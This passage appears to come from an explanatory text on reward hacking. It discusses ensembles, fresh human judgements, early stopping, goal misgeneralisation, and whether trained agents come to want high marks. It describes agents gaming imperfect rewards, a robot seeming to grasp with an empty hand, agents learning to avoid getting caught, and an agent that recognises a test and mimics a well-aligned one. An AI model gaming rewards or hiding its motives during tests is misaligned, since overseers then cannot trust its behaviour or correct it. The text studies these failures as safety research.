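In Gao and colleagues' set-up, stopping training early had the same effect on the gold score as a KL penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. The performer should stop at f = 0.85, but the score is still rising smoothly at that point, so a developer needs another measure to know when to stop. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' tests cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. Such a check catches errors that the two judges do not share. If both judges like long answers, both scores keep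 rising and the developer continues training.

### More reward models and fresh judgements

An ensemble is a group of reward models that developers train separately, for instance on different samples of comparisons. The agent can then receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose three models score the performance at f = 6 as 7.0, 5.1 and 3.9. The lowest score is close to the true value of 3.4, so the agent no longer gains by going there. Taking the lowest score works for errors that come from a small sample or from chance variation in one training run. But if all three models learned only from performers with almost no flourish, they may all extrapolate to about 7.0. Aouad and colleagues cite research finding that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Yang and colleagues describe their random removal of criteria as an implicit ensemble, which also only softened the decline.

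Fresh human judgements can correct mistakes that every model in an ensemble shares. If evaluators compared performances at f = 1 and f = 2, they would prefer f = 1, and a retrained reward model could learn that flourish has a cost. Christiano and colleagues needed such judgements throughout training to stop their Pong agent from playing endless rallies. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with new labels, would add

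βd ln k

to the final gold score. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds would add about 1.4. They did not test this, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in each round. New rounds also leave the loss from random noise, which α reflects, as it was.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can make optimisation safe in their model. At each update, the person scores the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and the agent improves these for a short time. The proof requires that the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond. Without the condition on waste, the agent could destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once. Repeated updates lead to the best possible state if the agent can also hold every omitted attribute constant, which is hard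 to arrange for attributes that nobody has thought of.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves the more modest guarantee that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a reward repaired with feedback is at least as good as a reference policy. The agent should then not end up worse than it started, but it may still fall well short of what evaluators would like best.

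These defences all depend on evaluators noticing the harm. More comparisons of the same footage would not have revealed that the robot hand was empty, and more votes from people who like agreement would repeat their bias. Of these defences, only fresh judgements add information about what people value. They are also the slowest, because people have to keep evaluating the agent as its behaviour changes.

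### Marks, features or the quality itself

Even a better reward does not settle which goals the agent learns to pursue. Suppose that training stops at f = 0.8. The performer may want high marks, may have acquired a taste for flourishes, or may care whether the performance is good. All these motives can produce the same movements and the same reward. They lead to different behaviour only in new situations, such as before an audience that dislikes flourishes, or with nobody watching. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a deployed agent pursues goals at odds with those that training rewarded. It can happen even if the reward contains no error.

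A performer may come to want marks because they are the only thing training always reinforces. A performer who cared about quality would stop at f = 0.85, with a score of 6.47, while one who wanted marks would continue to a score of 7.00. Long enough training therefore favours the performer who wants marks. Byrnes's argument that agents learn to avoid getting caught has the same form. Wanting marks differs from wanting people's approval, since the evaluators would dislike the highest-scoring performance, at f = 6.

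But an agent can earn marks through a simple habit, without any idea of marks, and training will then strengthen the habit. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread to answers where the reward for them did not apply, which looks more like a habit than an attempt to please anyone. Habits are easy to learn, and an agent may acquire them before it can predict a judge's marks. However, if Sibley is right that a feature can help one work and spoil another, a fixed habit will often reduce the reward, and training on varied work should favour an agent that judges each case as a whole.

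Such an agent might have learned the quality itself. Evaluators are right most of the time, and a language model has already read a great deal about what people find graceful before its first reward. It could treat rewards as evidence of what evaluators value, as the dog trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiments seemed to expect. But training penalises the agent for being right whenever the specification is consistently wrong. The agent is most likely to keep pursuing the quality itself if those errors are small, or if training stops before it finds them.

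An agent may also have some of each motive, and "want" may be too strong a word for a collection of learned tendencies. Developers can test for these motives by changing or removing the judge, or by setting tasks that a favourite feature would spoil. These tests should expose a habit fairly easily. They are less reliable for an agent that wants high marks, because if it recognises the test, it can behave like an agent that cares about quality.
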